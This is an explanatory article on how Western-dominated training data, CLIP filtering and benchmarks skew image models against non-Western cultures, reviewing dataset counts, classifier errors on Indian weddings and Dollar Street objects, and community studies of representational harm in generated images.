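# Non-Western cultures in machine-learning datasets, and whether culturally specific datasets improve generative models

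## Datasets, generative models and representational harm

A generative model is a program that produces new images, music or text after learning from a large collection of examples. The most widely used collections draw heavily on material from North America and Europe. ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs used to train many image systems, comes mainly from Western and wealthy countries. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, give this as one reason commercial software recognises objects poorly in low-income and non-Western households. Rostamzadeh, Denton and Petrini (2021), in *Ethics and Creativity in Computer Vision*, argue that a generative model unavoidably learns any bias in its data and reproduces it in its output.

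One proposed remedy is the culturally specific dataset, built deliberately from the works, objects or practices of one culture. KaoKore, for example, contains faces from Japanese picture scrolls, and se-Shweshwe contains images of Southern African dresses. Whether these datasets improve the models is a separate question from whether they benefit the people depicted.

### Training sets, benchmarks and fine-tuning

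Suppose a user in Chennai asks an image generator for "a bride" and gets a woman in a white gown every time. Each picture is accurate for many brides, but many Indian brides wear red, so the user has some reason to wonder what data the model was trained on.

A generative model learns from its training set, which for a text-to-image model usually means millions of pictures from the web with their captions. Developers compare models on a benchmark, which is a fixed test. A skewed benchmark can hide a skewed training set. For example, if 20 of the 1,000 wedding photographs in a test show brides in red saris, a model that fails on all 20 can still score 98% overall.

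Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as 2,000 photographs of South Indian weddings. It needs far less data and computing power than training from scratch, so it is the obvious use for a small cultural collection.

### How rare examples go missing

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two competing neural networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues compared to counterfeiters and police in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real training images and generated ones, and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to tell the two apart and adjusting the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited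 capacity, training ends with the generator matching its training data exactly, so brides in red would appear as often as they do in the photographs. Real networks don't achieve this. A discriminator that scores one image at a time will accept a convincing white gown however many came before it, and no single image shows that red saris are missing from the output. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) describes a similar asymmetry in the mathematics, where on one standard account training penalises implausible images heavily but missing kinds of image only mildly.

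Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, used software to label every pixel of 10,000 generated scenes with one of 336 object classes, and compared the totals with those for real photographs. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. The generator drew the scene as if nobody had been standing there, rather than drawing smudged people, and average picture quality stayed high.

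*Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes diffusion models as a foundation for many modern text-to-image systems. These models learn by restoring images that have been corrupted with noise. The idea goes back to *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015), and *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that it could produce high-quality images. In the 2020 paper's procedure, random noise is added to a training image at one of 1,000 levels, and a network is trained to predict that noise by reducing the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of 1,000 steps. In a text-to-image system, the prompt steers those predictions. At the first steps, almost no image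 is visible, so the network's best estimate of the finished image is roughly an average of all the training images that fit the prompt, weighted by how often they occur. If 98 of every 100 training images captioned "bride" show white gowns, most predictions will steer the image toward a white gown. Even a model that had learned this training set perfectly would produce a white gown 98 times in 100.

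A more specific prompt, such as "a Tamil bride", changes what a model is likely to produce, but training sets contain few examples for it to draw on. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in five large training sets and tested 34 models on them. Ten were versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, and 24 were image generators. Performance on a concept rose linearly only as the number of examples grew exponentially, so going from 100 pictures to 1,000 improved it about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A large share of concepts were rare in every set. For CLIP's image recognition, the pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million training samples most similar to the test images. This control did not cover the generators, for which the evidence is only a consistent correlation.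 *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) studies a number that is important for anyone building a small cultural dataset, the "imitation threshold", which is the smallest number of training images of a concept from which a model can produce something recognisable as that concept.

Scarce data is only part of the explanation, however. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) tested multilingual generators with prompts that name a thing but no culture, using about 7,900 annotated images from 15 language and culture regions. It concludes that models often have the cultural capability but that it is "insufficiently activated", and its method improved results even without further training. A model that produces a white gown may therefore still have had red saris in its training data. By contrast, *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, found that Western bias from the original training data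 persisted through targeted fine-tuning. The model's developers attribute the bias to the makeup of open web-scale data, but this is an informed guess, since they concede that the imbalance is hard to quantify at that size.

### Two automatic scores

Developers rarely look at thousands of brides one by one. They use scores.

A distribution distance measures how far a set of generated images or sounds is from a reference set, after an existing neural network has converted each item into a list of numbers. A lower score means the sets are closer. The common versions are the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and kernel inception distance (KID) for images, and the Fréchet audio distance (FAD) for sound.

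A model's FID depends on the reference images used to compute it. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 for their model against its training images and 5.24 for the same model against held-out test images. A generator that produces only white gowns can therefore score very well against a reference set of white gowns.

A CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP turns each into a vector, or list of numbers, and the score rises as the two vectors point in more similar directions. CLIP learned from captioned images on the web, so the score reflects how people name and picture things there.

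Using CLIP to evaluate generated images is a particular problem for cultural questions. Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP models were weakest on concepts that were rare in training. A generator is likely to get those same concepts wrong, so CLIP may be least reliable where evaluation is most useful.

### Representational harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harm in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a group of an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or housing. Representational harm occurs when a system's depiction of a group changes what people believe about it, and with that the group's standing in society. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that this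 harm affects every member of the group, including those who never see the output.

Katzman and colleagues studied image tagging, software that attaches descriptive words to photographs, but their categories also apply fairly well to image generators. Stereotyping spreads an over-generalised belief that helps keep a group in a low position; a generator that set every Indian wedding in a poor village would do this. Erasure is failure to recognise a group or things tied to its identity, as when the prompt "a Tamil bride" produces a woman in a white gown. Demeaning portrayal marks a group as less worthy of respect. Their own example is a tagger that trivialises a religious group's tradition by labelling its wedding clothes "costume". They also describe reifying, which means treating the boundaries of a social group as natural and fixed, as if someone's appearance could show whether they belong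 to it.

Exoticising is a later addition, from work on images of India. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) uses "exoticism" for the over-amplification of certain features of a culture, often making the depiction less accurate. Exoticism differs from ordinary stereotyping because the features persist whatever else the prompt includes. A broader term for the result is cultural flattening, the reduction of a culture to a few markers that recur whatever the subject.

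The test used the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw people from 16 countries doing activities such as cooking, hiking and working, with 25 images per prompt. CLIP was then used to compare each picture with plain pictures of a "person" from the same country. A high similarity score means that the activity barely changed the image. The average was 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 countries of the "Global South", with Papua New Guinea highest at 0.88. In the generated images, Egyptians on aeroplanes wore the striped headcloth of the pharaohs.

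The pictures are stronger evidence than the CLIP scores. Ghosh and colleagues argue that CLIP adds no bias because Stable Diffusion already uses it, but this doesn't quite follow. If CLIP encodes unfamiliar places coarsely, it will give pictures from those places high similarity scores even where the clothes differ. In the manual check they describe, they looked for the reverse error, similar clothes with a low score.

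Fixing one kind of harm can also produce another. Katzman and colleagues point out that removing a group's tags prevents demeaning mistakes but erases the group. Similarly, a developer who tries to correct erasure in a generative model by putting henna and gold on every Indian bride, even in everyday settings such as a supermarket, replaces erasure with exoticism.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants from several countries judged generated images. Some called the Western default a representational harm, while others accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs some default and objected only that it was always Western.

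### "Western", "culture" and countries

"Western" usually refers to North America and Western Europe. "Non-Western" covers everywhere else, so it puts Japan and Papua New Guinea in one category only because neither is Western. "Global South" is also problematic, and Ghosh and colleagues keep it in quotation marks because Western usage associates it with backwardness.

Their results show how rough these divisions are. When they added the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians, the generator replaced everyday clothes with feathered headgear. Even a prompt for Indigenous Americans in caps produced feathers, although the same prompt without "Indigenous" produced caps. Within India, the generator gave Muslims religious headgear in settings where people often remove or change it, and dressed people from the Northeast in red whatever they were doing. Comparing whole countries,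 such as India and Britain, would hide these differences.

Studies use countries as a proxy for culture mostly for practical reasons. A photograph may carry a location, a participant can state a nationality, and a generator can act on a prompt like "person from Libya getting groceries". Culture is harder to record. For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) recruited 36 participants by country, in Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, and the group still spanned ten linguistic groups. The paper also rejects the idea that a community has a single "true" representation against which an image could be marked right or wrong. A South Asian family has no agreed appearance, unlike a particular mosque.

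### Four claims

Discussions of bias in datasets often run together four claims that need different evidence:

1. A dataset lacks a culture. Few of the training pictures captioned "bride" show South Indian weddings.
2. A model performs worse on that culture. It mislabels such weddings, draws them badly or leaves them out.
3. The output harms people. The pictures erase, stereotype, exoticise or demean South Indians.
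4. A new dataset reduces that harm. After training on South Indian wedding photographs, the model does less of it.

The test for each of the nine cases that follow is which of these claims its evidence supports.

Researchers can settle the first claim by counting, at least where the data are open. Testing the second requires a benchmark that includes the culture in question, and the second does not follow automatically from the first, as the dormant capabilities described in *Where Culture Fades* suggest. The third is harder to test because harms such as erasure and stereotyping are theoretical constructs, which researchers can only infer from things they can observe, as Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) note in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*. Katzman and colleagues add that no measurement corresponds to a single kind of harm. For example, a gap in accuracy between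 two groups might indicate stereotyping, erasure or neither, so researchers have to argue for their interpretation. Yee and colleagues found systematic disparities by race and gender in Twitter's automatic photo cropping, but still concluded that fairness metrics alone could not capture the risk of representational harm.

As a remedy, they proposed dropping that cropping method and giving users more control over their pictures, neither of which involved a new dataset.

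The fourth claim requires the most evidence, because it can only be tested by comparing harm before and after a model is trained on the new dataset. A lower FID or a higher CLIP score is evidence of less harm only if someone has shown that the score tracks harm. Cultural insiders, people who belong to the culture depicted or have long lived in it, are the obvious judges. A new dataset can also cause harm. Rostamzadeh and colleagues warn that generative tools make it easier to extract styles from marginalised cultures without investing in them or giving the community a say, and a model could become very good at depicting Tamil weddings through this kind of extraction.

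## ImageNet and Open Images: countries of origin and errors on Indian wedding photographs

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues at Google Brain (2017) counted pictures by country of origin in ImageNet and Open Images, which developers often used because they were free. Such counts can show whether a dataset lacks a culture. ImageNet's 2011 release contains 14 million pictures, and Open Images, released in 2016, lists about 9 million web addresses of openly licensed pictures. The team also trained classifiers (programs that label pictures) on each collection and tested them on wedding photographs found by people in Hyderabad, India.

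### Counting the countries

Neither collection records where its pictures come from, so the team inferred countries from the text around the pictures and from data attached to their web addresses. This worked for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and for a smaller share of ImageNet.

Of the Open Images pictures whose location could be identified, over 32% came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. Only 1% came from China and 2% from India, although more than a third of the world's people live in those two countries. Of the ImageNet pictures whose location could be identified, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

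The 2 million pictures with known locations may not resemble the other 7 million, but the two groups would have to be very different to change the result. India has roughly 18% of the world's population. For 18% of Open Images to be Indian, about 23% of the unlocated pictures would have to come from India, more than ten times the share among the located ones. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019), a Facebook study, found the same gaps using location data from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It mapped the Flickr pictures in ImageNet, Open Images and a third collection, COCO, and found that all three had far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations.

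### Bridegrooms labelled "chain mail"

Shankar and colleagues took two publicly available classifiers of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and one on Open Images. They asked raters in Hyderabad to find pictures online that matched labels such as "bridegroom" and showed a community the raters identified with. Both classifiers gave the correct label a much lower probability for the bridegrooms in these pictures than for those in the ImageNet and Open Images test sets. The ImageNet classifier often labelled the Indian bridegrooms "chain mail", and others "cloth", "academic gown" or "vestment".

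To find the cause of the error, the team mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the label. In every case they looked at, it was the face, even though embroidered wedding clothes can look a little like armour. They call this surprising and don't explain it.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since a classifier usually does better on test pictures gathered in the same way as its training pictures than on any new collection, Indian or not. A second test avoids this problem by comparing pictures from 15 countries, all drawn from one large store of web images. The Open Images classifier gave high confidence scores to nearly all the bridegrooms from the United States and Australia, but its scores for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. For some other categories, the scores barely differed between countries. The paper presents the results as likelihood curves and gives no error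 rates, so we can't tell what percentage of Indian bridegrooms were mislabelled as armour.

Shankar and colleagues point out another limit, which is that image classifiers helped select the pictures in both tests. The Hyderabad raters used web search, which relies partly on classifiers, and the team used a classifier to pick out the pictures for the 15 countries. A wedding picture that no classifier can recognise would rarely get into either test, so the real gap is probably larger than the one they measured.

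This is good evidence that the datasets lack Indian weddings and that the models do worse on them, but much weaker evidence of harm. Failing to recognise a bridegroom fits Katzman and colleagues' definition of erasure, and the label "chain mail" is similar to their "costume" example. But the raters' job was to supply pictures, and nobody reported asking them what they thought of the labels.

### Soap, spices and income

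To test classifiers without relying on web search, DeVries and colleagues used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday things, such as soap, stoves and toothbrushes, taken in 264 homes in 54 countries. They ran about 20,000 of these pictures through one model trained on public data and five commercial recognition services, including Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's. They counted a system as correct on a picture if human annotators accepted any of its first five labels.

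All six systems labelled a bar of soap from a home in Nepal as food. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

Poor households are concentrated in particular countries, so these two gaps overlap. To separate them, the team looked only at the 2,221 pictures from India, and accuracy still rose with income. Some of what looks like a cultural gap is therefore a gap in wealth. Even in a dataset built for a single culture, pictures from well-off homes in Chennai might do little to improve accuracy on pictures from poor homes in the same city.

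Two features of the test make the gap harder to interpret. All the annotators worked in the United States, although the team thinks this had very little effect. Dollar Street also labels some objects by their use. In poor homes, "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps food cool, so a system that labels it "pot" is wrong only in a narrow sense. Other differences are visual. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compared the same kinds of objects in rich and poor homes, and found that sofas differed most in colour and texture and kitchen sinks in shape.

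### How the skew arises

Shankar and colleagues note that the creators of ImageNet and Open Images tried to encourage diversity. The skew came from ordinary decisions, most of which seemed reasonable to the people who made them.

Large datasets are expensive to build, so most developers reuse the few that are free. ImageNet and Open Images began as academic benchmarks and were not designed to cover every use. A developer in India who can't afford to collect new data would probably train on them anyway.

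Such datasets take their pictures from the web, especially from Flickr, which supplied all of COCO and part of ImageNet. *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) collected Flickr pictures for every African country and compared four of those countries with European ones of similar population. Switzerland had 129,518 pictures with location data, about 18 times as many as Sierra Leone, which had 7,303. Searching by country name also works badly for some places. Among the search results for "Chad" that had location data, only 5% came from Chad and 55% came from the United States, presumably because Chad is also a man's name.

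Visitors took most of the pictures that do come from Africa. In a sample of 2,000 pictures per country, the ratio of pictures taken by foreigners to pictures taken by locals was about 2.7 to 1 in Sierra Leone and more than 4 to 1 in Djibouti. In Switzerland, locals took the majority. These figures depend on where photographers say they live, so an emigrant visiting family counts as a foreigner. About 90% of the sampled pictures showed public places, in both Europe and Africa. Switzerland has so many pictures that the remaining 10% still includes many of kitchens and bedrooms, but for Sierra Leone that 10% is about 700 pictures. Around 80% of the African pictures were marked "All Rights Reserved", which further reduces the number available.

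DeVries and colleagues explain that most dataset builders started from a list of English nouns and searched the web for pictures tagged with each one. This left out clothes, festivals and household items with no English name. The list did include American terms such as "infielder", a position in baseball, and the Hyderabad raters struggled to find anyone from their own communities to match it. Translation alone doesn't solve this, because the same word brings up different pictures in different languages. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for "wedding" in English and then in Hindi, the results looked clearly different.

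The last step is filtering. Newer collections such as LAION and DataComp contain billions of pictures with text from the web, too many to check by hand, so their builders used CLIP, the model that matches images to captions, to discard pairs whose picture and text didn't seem to match. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this procedure on 12.8 million pairs from the pool behind DataComp, keeping the 30% with the highest scores. English text passed 48% of the time, more often than any other language, followed mostly by Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French.

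English made up 35.5% of the pool before filtering. These figures imply that it made up about 57% afterwards, and that only about one in five pairs in other languages survived. This is because CLIP was trained on English captions, so it is poor at detecting whether a Telugu caption fits its picture. Hong and colleagues also found that the filter discarded pictures from non-Western countries' web domains more often than those from Western ones. They call the pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that were already scarce lost the largest share of their data. The differences between countries were smaller in English text alone, so language seems to cause much of the effect.

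### How benchmarks reward the skew

Developers kept these filters because the filters raised their models' scores. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind measured effects that those scores miss. They trained versions of a CLIP-like model on 10 billion image-text pairs each. One version was trained only on pairs with English captions. Another was trained on pairs from the whole web, with captions in other languages machine-translated into English, so that any difference would come mainly from the images and the content of their captions. They trained each version three times to check that the differences weren't due to chance.

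| Test | English captions only | Whole web, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO, matching pictures to captions | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Dollar Street, gap between richest and poorest homes | 32.5 points | 27.4 points |

A developer who looked only at the first two rows would keep the English filter as an improvement. ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of Western pictures, so failing to recognize places in Tehran lowers a model's scores on them only slightly. The English-only model labelled Tehran's Milad Tower as Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal.

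Scores on these benchmarks influenced which data people used. According to Hong and colleagues, the builders of LAION and DataComp set their CLIP thresholds to get the best results on a chosen set of tests, including accuracy on ImageNet. They therefore used a skewed benchmark to help select training data for the next generation of models, which then did well on that benchmark.

On concepts chosen by native speakers of five languages, the model trained on global data did better than the English-only model for Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin, but about the same for Tamil and Swahili. So removing the English filter might not help a model much in recognizing a Tamil bride. Pouget and colleagues didn't test for stereotyping, which they treat as a separate subject.

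As a compromise, they suggest training on the whole web first and then briefly on English data. With five parts global training to one part English, a model scored 45.9% on landmarks, better than the English-only model, and 70.3% on ImageNet, almost exactly the same. The English phase takes little extra training, but it preserved only about two of the nearly six points that global data had added on landmarks.

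A larger comparison suggests that the problem extends well beyond one model family. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models, from older classifiers to versions of CLIP trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. As ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on other standard benchmarks rose about 2.5 times as fast as accuracy on household objects from around the world. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between images from Europe and Africa was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

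The tripling is less serious than it sounds. The weakest models were bound to have small gaps, because a model that recognises almost nothing fails equally everywhere. Accuracy on African images also rose, but accuracy on European images rose almost twice as fast. On GeoDE, a second set of household objects from six world regions, accuracy improved at similar rates across regions. The results may differ because Dollar Street deliberately includes very poor homes. Still, the best CLIP model had a gap of 17 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE, which an average score would hide.

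### Web-scale data in 2025 and 2026

Newer datasets are hundreds of times larger than ImageNet, but their geography is similar. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied English captions in three collections widely used to train image models, including the current version of LAION. They took captions mentioning any of 20 everyday subjects, such as "house", "kitchen" or "wedding dress", and used a language model to find place names and match them to countries. Of the captions that named a place, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. The number of pictures from a country had a correlation of 0.82 with the size of its economy.

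This method has the same weakness as the 2017 count, because more than half of the captions, and over 80% of those for kitchens, name no place. The missing locations could bias the estimate in either direction. For example, people may be less likely to mention a location that seems ordinary to them, in which case the true American share would be higher.

The clearest result is that South America's share was 26.4% in LAION's Spanish captions, compared with 1.8% in the English ones. The pictures exist on the web, but a developer who keeps only English captions discards most of them. More pictures of a country don't guarantee a fuller view of it. Norway appears more often than Mexico but with less variety, mainly as mountains and bridges. The Mexican pictures are more varied partly because they include police and migrants, so they don't give a balanced view either.

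Basu and colleagues also examined Stable Diffusion 1.3, an image generator trained on LAION. They prompted it for images of each subject in each country and compared the results with real photographs. The generated images looked fairly realistic but covered very little of the range in the real photographs, which were on average 2.7 times as varied. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that some newer generators skew towards poverty, making India, Nigeria and Colombia look poorer and more run-down than Britain or Japan.

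More data alone may be the answer. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They trained models on 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, without filtering for language or quality, and compared them with models trained for just as long on 10 billion pairs, each seen ten times. The extra data made no significant difference on the Western benchmarks, but it did on tests of cultural diversity. For example, one model's accuracy at guessing which country a Dollar Street picture came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

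Guessing the country is an odd measure of cultural understanding, since a model could do it by relying on clichés. The gap between income groups is a better measure. Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger dataset reduced disparities, and on GeoDE it mostly did, by about a point. But on Dollar Street, the income gap for their largest model fell only from 33.0 points with 10 billion pairs to 32.1 with 100 billion, and for their middle-sized model it rose slightly. The larger dataset still came from the web, and only 0.036% of it was in Telugu, the main language of Hyderabad.

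Two later papers found similar gaps. *STAMP* (2026) found that better models improved on every income group in Dollar Street, with larger gains on richer homes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) found that CLIP's scores for how well images matched their labels still generally rose with household income. Replacing an object's name with a description of its function made recognition more even across incomes, which means that some of the gap comes from the labels, as with the pot labelled "refrigerator".

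The gap isn't always between the West and everywhere else, so "non-Western" is a poor guide to where a model will fail. *Polytropos* (2026), a study of how models describe museum objects, found that automatic identification of an object's culture was correct for 80% of objects from East Asia, 55% from Europe and 25% from the Americas. This doesn't contradict the Dollar Street results, because a model can be good at identifying Chinese porcelain and still bad at recognizing kitchens in rural China.

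A small experiment by Richards and colleagues provides the best evidence that a better dataset can narrow the accuracy gap between regions. They took a model trained on ImageNet and used Dollar Street pictures to retrain only its last layer, which turns visual features into labels. On Dollar Street pictures the model hadn't seen, accuracy rose from 23% to 77%, and the gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Much of that improvement probably came from the model learning Dollar Street's unusual labels. The result on GeoDE is more convincing, because other people collected that dataset and the model never trained on it. Accuracy on GeoDE rose from 65% to 77%, and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. The rest of the model didn't change, so it must already have been detecting many of the visual features needed to recognise these objects.

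## How South Asian participants judged AI images of their own cultures

For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri and three colleagues at Google asked people from South Asia what they thought of how AI images depicted their cultures, which recognition tests don't measure. Of the 36 participants, 15 identified with Pakistan, 13 with India and 8 with Bangladesh. Seventeen were academic researchers, nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields, and the other ten knew the culture from living in it.

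Each participant attended two 90-minute discussions with others from the same country. The first was about good and bad depictions of their culture in existing media. Participants then suggested prompts, which the researchers edited into a set of 120. For instance, they changed "A day in Lahore" to "People spending their day in Lahore", so that a model wouldn't simply draw daylight. The researchers ran each prompt through two of four image generators (DALL-E, Imagen, Parti and Stable Diffusion), picked at random, and kept the first two images from each. In the second discussion, each participant reviewed the images for four or five prompts and noted what the models had done well and badly.

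### Missing lovers, American churches and dusty streets

Some images failed to show their subject. For "Heer Ranjha", a famous folk story about two lovers from rural Punjab, DALL-E generated a single man dressed like a king or a warrior and left out Heer. None of the models could imitate well-known South Asian painters such as Sadequain, which participants found especially frustrating because they had just seen good imitations of Monet and Picasso.

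Other images showed a dominant culture instead of the one participants expected. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. The dominant culture was sometimes Indian. Prompts about Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours protesters killed in 1952 while demanding official status for Bengali, produced images with Hindi text. Bangladeshi and Pakistani participants saw Indian culture used to represent the whole region, and Indian participants saw upper-caste North Indian culture used to represent all of India. A dataset labelled "South Asian" but filled mostly with North Indian pictures would not fix this problem.

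The remaining complaints were about stereotypes. For the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", Stable Diffusion and DALL-E generated images of dusty streets and signs of poverty. A Pakistani participant had hoped to see the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork. Prompts about the daily life of Dalits, who are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, produced images of dirt and hardship but none of singing or dancing. When the prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the images showed an upper-caste celebration.

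### What an accuracy score would miss

A good enough accuracy test could catch some of these failures, such as a picture without Heer or writing that isn't in Bengali script. The Peshawar failure is harder to catch, because the city does have dusty streets and rickshaws. Each image fits its prompt, so there is no reason to expect a low CLIP score.

Participants objected to how such images add to the ones people have already seen. One woman from India said that people abroad often ask her if the country is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. A Bangladeshi participant had grown up being taken for Indian. A picture of Language Day with Hindi text repeats that mistake on a day that honors the Bengali language.

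What participants noticed also depended on their background. A Dalit academic described the caste stereotypes in depth, while other Indian participants did not pick them out. The Pakistani and Bangladeshi groups raised the "Indianness" of supposedly South Asian images much more forcefully than the Indian groups did. An average rating from Indian annotators could therefore miss both problems.

These accounts are much more direct evidence of harm than a classifier's error rate, but they have limits. Participants had to speak English, and Qadri and colleagues think the group came largely from the urban upper classes. Four images per prompt are too few to show how often a model makes a given mistake. Participants also described how they felt and how they feared the images would affect other people's beliefs, but the researchers did not measure whether those beliefs changed.

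Not everyone wanted the models to improve. One Indian participant worried that a generator that could imitate kalamkari, a traditional textile art, would make the work easier to mass-produce and push its makers further into obscurity. A participant from Pakistan wondered whether it would be better to opt out altogether.

### Gemini in eight countries

The four generators in the 2023 study are now old, so its findings may be out of date. *Back to the Communities* tested Google's Gemini in 2025. Its researchers held workshops with 34 people, then wrote 13 prompts on subjects such as breakfasts and birthday parties. They generated three images per prompt for each of eight countries, 312 in all. For each country, one of the researchers and about two other people from the same culture rated and discussed the images.

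The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and found about half of those demeaning. Several of their complaints match those of the South Asian participants. Evaluators from Qazaqstan saw clothes that mixed Qazaq, Uzbek and Russian elements, and Ugandan evaluators saw grass-thatched huts and poor neighbourhoods even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital.

Images of Western countries also contained stereotypes. Images of an Irish birthday party included leprechaun hats and shamrocks. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every one of its images, so a program that only counted stereotypes would rank Switzerland as the country with the worst problem. But the Swiss found none of their images demeaning, whereas the Ugandans found 60% of theirs demeaning. On tourism, the Swiss said the images matched an idealised picture that Switzerland itself promotes, while a Ugandan evaluator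 thought hers would put visitors off.

Each percentage comes from about three people, so it could easily change with different participants. The Nigerian group found only 3% of its images demeaning, but its members agreed with each other slightly less often than chance would predict. The only woman in the group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, saw something demeaning in one picture of "a person in Nigeria", while two men did not. A group of two women and one man could have produced quite a different figure for Nigeria.

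Similar prompts sometimes gave suspiciously similar images, possibly because Gemini, a closed app, reused earlier results. Some products also rewrite a prompt before the image model runs, which can add stereotypes. Researchers therefore can't tell from an app's images which stage introduced a stereotype.

### Students looking for failures in Ghana, Nigeria and India

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, used a much larger group. They worked with universities in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), and Mangalore and Phagwara (India), avoiding India's biggest cities. After training workshops, more than 500 students tried to make image generators fail, which is known as red teaming. For each prompt, a student saw 12 images from a mix of models, submitted any that seemed harmful and explained why. This produced 26,139 pairs of prompts and images.

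Many of the failures resemble those from 2023. For "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", a model drew a white man operating on a sheep instead of a surgeon from the Ewe, a people of Ghana. Another image showed the goddess Saraswati with a guitar instead of a veena. "Bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies, so even naming India in the prompt may not help a user in Chennai, in South India.

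The students also reported problems that the form's standard list of harms, such as violence and hate, didn't cover, including two that an outsider would miss. The prompt "An African man waving" produced a man waving with his left hand, which is frowned upon in the Ghanaian student's community. A prompt for Indian children "greeting their elders with respect" produced children shaking hands, but a student in Karnataka expected them to touch the elders' feet.

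Other submissions are harder to blame on the model. Some students asked for images of things that break religious rules, such as Muslims gambling in Mecca, and then reported the model for producing them. Whether a model should refuse such requests is a separate question from whether it depicts Muslims badly. Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a model should do in these cases.

The students were looking for failures, so the 26,139 examples can't be used to estimate how common failures are. Only 15.3% of the submissions included the written comments used to analyze new kinds of harm, and that analysis left out Nigeria because almost none of its submissions had comments. Still, the collection shows that insiders in places far from Lahore and Dhaka find the same broad types of failure in a range of models, along with some that the South Asian study didn't report.

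### Automatic measurement across countries

A workshop can't discuss enough images to show how often something happens. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) used five open model families to generate images of 36 subjects, from houses to brides and grooms, for China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and also with no country named. When the images were grouped by similarity using CLIP, those with no country named were closest to the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892 out of 1. This fits what participants said about Western defaults. Chinese and Korean images were almost as similar to each other, at 0.888. The generators may not distinguish the two countries well, but some of the similarity could come from CLIP.

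The same researchers then had models edit an image five times in a row to make it represent a given country. Ratings by people from that country fell sharply while CLIP scores stayed flat or rose slightly, so a developer relying on CLIP would have missed the decline.

As an alternative, the researchers built a culture-aware score. A program retrieves Wikipedia text about the subject, a language model turns it into yes-or-no questions, and a second model answers them from the image. Among four versions of a picture, the highest-scoring one was also the human raters' best 73.8% of the time, and the lowest-scoring one was their worst 83.7% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

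This result is probably less impressive than it sounds. The raters tended to prefer the unedited image and dislike the most heavily edited one, but repeated editing also damages ordinary picture quality, and the human rating averaged image quality and cultural representation. A score that detected only blur and distortion might therefore have matched the ratings fairly well too.

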